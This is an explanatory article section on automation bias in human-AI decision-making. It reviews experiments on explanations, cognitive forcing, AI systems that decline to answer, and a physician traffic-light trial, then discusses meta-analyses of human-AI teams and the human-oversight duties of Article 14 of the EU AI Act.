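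People and the AI together did better than either alone, but the explanations did not significantly improve on the confidence display. They made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong, so the gains from accepting right answers and the losses from accepting wrong ones nearly cancelled. In a pilot with beer reviews, highlighting the evidence for both possible answers weakened this effect but did not improve overall accuracy compared with highlighting the evidence for the AI's answer alone.

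Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found in 2023 that explanations could reduce over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer with the explanation took less effort than solving the task, according to a summary of their five studies with 731 people in *AI Watchdog* (2026). Their participants worked on mazes. Finding the way through a large maze is slow, but if the AI draws its proposed route, a person can quickly see whether the line crosses a wall. In the earlier rule that checking is worthwhile when f × L > c, the drawn route lowers c, the effort a check takes.

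Many explanations don't make a prediction easier to check. A doctor given a paragraph on why an X-ray shows pneumonia still has to read the X-ray. If a model has learned a wrong rule from its labels, an accurate explanation of its prediction can make the mistake more convincing. The charity's classifier could correctly highlight the Shiba Inu's reddish coat and pointed ears as the features it used, and a volunteer who didn't know the breed would see two good reasons to believe "fox".

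Studies of language models have found similar results. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a large experiment in which explanations alone increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People over-relied less when the answer cited sources or when a wrong explanation visibly contradicted itself. Sources help readers check an answer only if they open them. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites evidence that citations can increase trust even when they barely support the claim.

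### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another approach is to interrupt the habit of accepting the AI's answer. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this "cognitive forcing" in 2021 with 199 people who were choosing healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI. In one version, people had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion. In another they had to wait for it, and in a third they saw it only if they asked. People in these three versions over-relied on the AI less than those who saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away.

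They also gave the lowest ratings to the versions that reduced over-reliance the most. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) likewise notes that such measures often reduce usability and satisfaction. A software company may remove a feature that people dislike, and an employee may switch it off if the settings allow it.

The benefit was larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking, and forcing may not help at all in some settings. In a later experiment cited in *AI Watchdog*, 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients were likely to become violent. Three kinds of forcing did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among participants who did not enjoy effortful thinking.

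Answering before seeing the advice is useful because any disagreement then marks a case that deserves a second look, but the person may still resolve the disagreement badly. Everyone in Bo and colleagues' experiment answered first, including the group given plain advice, and over-reliance still occurred. First answers may also become less independent over time, as they did when people worked with Glickman and Sharot's biased classifier.

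The main drawback of requiring people to answer before they see the prediction is the extra time it takes. If a hospital buys software to read X-rays faster, but radiologists must still read each X-ray fully before seeing the output, most of the time saving disappears. The hospital could require a first answer for only a random sample of X-rays, but that would measure over-reliance more than prevent it.

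### Systems that decline to answer

A system can also withhold its answer when its confidence is low. If the charity's classifier gives no answer for the 110 blurred photographs, it gets ten of the other 890 wrong. Its accuracy on the photographs it labels rises from 94% to 98.9%.

Volunteers then have the extra work of identifying the animals in the 110 blurred photographs. If they get 70% right, the charity ends up with 880 + 77 = 957 correct answers, compared with 940 if it had accepted all the classifier's answers. If they get fewer than 55% right, the charity would have done better to use the classifier's guesses.

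People's accuracy can also depend on what they see when a system declines to make a prediction. Elizabeth Bondi and colleagues tested this with wildlife conservation photographs in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2022). People were more accurate when the screen showed that the system had declined but did not show its guess. People who see a guess can be drawn towards it, even if the system has classed it as unreliable.

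All ten mistakes among the answered photographs now involve Shiba Inus. A volunteer who learns that the classifier declines when it is unsure has good reason to check its remaining answers less. As with a confidence display, checking less is sensible for most photographs, but it makes people less likely to notice a mistake the classifier has learned to make confidently.

### A traffic light for medical advice

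A 2026 trial tried to improve on a model's own confidence by also asking other models. Qazi, Ali and colleagues reported it in a preprint posted in June, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with AI training diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendation for each. The researchers had put clinically significant errors into three of the six recommendations.

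A control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on medical benchmarks, to remind them that it makes mistakes, and a rating and traffic light for each case. According to the trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rated their confidence in every recommendation, and the average determined the light's colour. GPT-5.1 also gave the recommendations, so it helped to rate its own advice.

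The light was red if the average rating was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green if it was 100%. Even a green light came with a standard safety warning.

Reviewers scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning without knowing who had seen the cues. Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The true benefit could be very small, or about as large as the 14-point harm from wrong advice in the 2025 trial. This trial provides some of the better evidence for any countermeasure, because the participants were doctors, the researchers assigned the cues at random, and the advice came from a recent model. But everyone who had the traffic light also saw the benchmark figure, so the trial does not show how much each cue contributed.

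The overall score also combines cases with good and bad advice. If the whole gain came from the three flawed recommendations, it was about 15 points on those cases. But physicians might instead have gained 20 points on the flawed recommendations and lost 5 on the sound ones, which gives almost the same average. In a hospital where only one recommendation in 20 was wrong, the average change would then be

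0.05 × 20 − 0.95 × 5 = −3.75 points

The same cues would improve results in the trial but worsen them in the hospital. If they did not worsen results when recommendations were sound, the hospital would gain about 0.8 points.

### When the checking models share the error

The researchers averaged three models so that one badly calibrated model would not decide the light's colour. This works when the models make different mistakes. Suppose ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy is 90%, and GPT-5.1 assigns 96% confidence to a wrong recommendation. If Claude assigns it 50% and Gemini 55%, the average is 67% and the light is red. But if all three learned the same outdated treatment from similar text, their ratings might be 96%, 94% and 95%. The light would be orange, or green if all three were completely certain. With the orange light, the physician would see an average confidence of 95% in a treatment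 that is wrong.

As with annotators, agreement between models is weak evidence if they tend to make the same mistakes. These three models come from different companies but probably learned from much of the same public text. In the film-question study by Marcoccia and colleagues, newer models from the same three companies all got the question about Monica's car wrong.

The trial probably made the traffic light look better than it would in practice, because the researchers planted errors that the rating models had no particular tendency to make themselves. In ordinary use, ChatGPT would produce the wrong recommendations, and GPT-5.1 would be rating its own errors. A harder test would use ChatGPT's real errors.

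Language models that act as checkers can also defer too much to what they are checking. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) had language models look for security flaws in computer code using notes from an analysis program, some of which were false. Across 16,572 audits with 11 model configurations, false assurances that a safety check was present reduced detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False warnings that a check was missing never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models tended to look for the check and find it.

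Liu and Gao told the models to treat the notes with care, much as a disclaimer would. The instruction that worked best at first failed on new examples. It worked better to have the model compare each note with the code in a separate step before the audit. When the notes gave false assurances, this step raised one model's accuracy by 12 points, and it did not lower accuracy when the notes were true. For a second model, the gain was about half as large and could have been due to chance. The separate step resembles the drawn route in the maze because the code shows whether a note is true.

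### When a human check improves on the better of the two

Even with a good interface, it is unclear whether a person should check the model at all. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. To put different tasks on one scale, they used Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores.

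People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but it did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. They illustrate this with two tasks from one study, which used the same design and an equally accurate AI for both. The table gives percentages, and its last two columns are estimates that assume people and the AI make mistakes independently and that people keep any answer they and the AI agree on.

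| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together | Disagreements resolved correctly | Result of always siding with the better one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying birds | 81 | 73 | 90 | 86 | 61 |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55 | 73 | 69 | 60 | 69 |

In the bird task, people picked the right side in most disagreements with the AI, far more often than if they had always kept their own answer. In the review task, people could not tell when to keep their own answer. They picked the right side in 60% of disagreements, but would have been right in 69% if they had always followed the AI. On the same assumptions, someone who picked the right side every time would have scored 95% on birds and 88% on reviews, so a person could have improved on the AI in both tasks.

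In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their analysis for generative AI, which includes chatbots and image generators. They covered 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Among the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than the better of the people alone and the AI alone (g = −0.35).

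The two reviews differ on explanations. In the 2024 review, neither explanations nor confidence displays made a significant difference. In the 2026 review, experiments with explanations showed larger gains over people working alone. Those gains don't establish that explanations help people spot the AI's mistakes. The AI usually did better than people at decision tasks, so an explanation that only made people agree with it more often would also have raised their scores, as Bansal and colleagues had warned.

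Dividing a task between a person and an AI looks more promising than having the person approve each answer. In the 2026 review, combined results were better in experiments where people and AI handled different parts of a task. Only three experiments in the 2024 review had assigned the parts in advance, and their average gain could have been due to chance. The 2026 comparison is exploratory, since tasks that are easy to divide may differ from other tasks in many ways. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers for the 2026 review, and the researchers checked only small samples.

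Comparing a human-AI combination with the better of the two is a severe test. Even if people and the AI are equally good, one will score higher by luck in any particular experiment, and the combination is then judged against that higher score. Wrong reference answers can also bias the comparison, because a person who rightly overrides the model is marked wrong if the reference answer contains the same mistake. Some human checks may therefore be more valuable than these averages suggest.

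### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The category covers listed uses such as screening job applicants, scoring people's credit and many kinds of police work, as well as AI in some regulated products, including many medical devices. A general chatbot is not high-risk merely because people rely on it, and the charity's animal classifier would fall outside the category.

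The main duty falls on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on the output, which the Act calls automation bias. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

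These duties were due to apply from August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for regulated products. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people at a distance, such as facial recognition on street cameras. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law can exempt police and border authorities where lawmakers consider the rule disproportionate. A second checker helps if one of the two is careless, but helps much less if both only compare the same two images, which is how the second check failed in the Robert Williams case.

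The best argument for the duty is that it applies to the companies and employers who control the working conditions. A clerk who has ten seconds per case, sees only a score and has no authority to disagree cannot correct a model, even if the clerk understands automation bias well. Article 14 gives a regulator grounds to object to these conditions. It also allows any of the measures above, from a traffic light to a required first answer.

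However, awareness alone has not removed the effect, either in the flight task or among physicians with AI training. A provider might meet the awareness requirement with a paragraph in the manual that changes nobody's decisions. The organisation could then blame the person who approved a wrong output, even though most people in that position would have approved it.

This objection is strong against the awareness clause but weaker against the rest of the article, which requires oversight to be effective. The reviews by Vaccaro and colleagues raise a different problem, which is that people who overrule a better model often make the result worse. But Article 14 requires that people be able to overrule the system, not that they do so often or review every case.

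A provider could show that its oversight works by giving typical users both right and wrong outputs and reporting how many of each they accept, with and without the safeguard. Article 14 does not require this test and sets no limit on the share of wrong outputs that users may accept.
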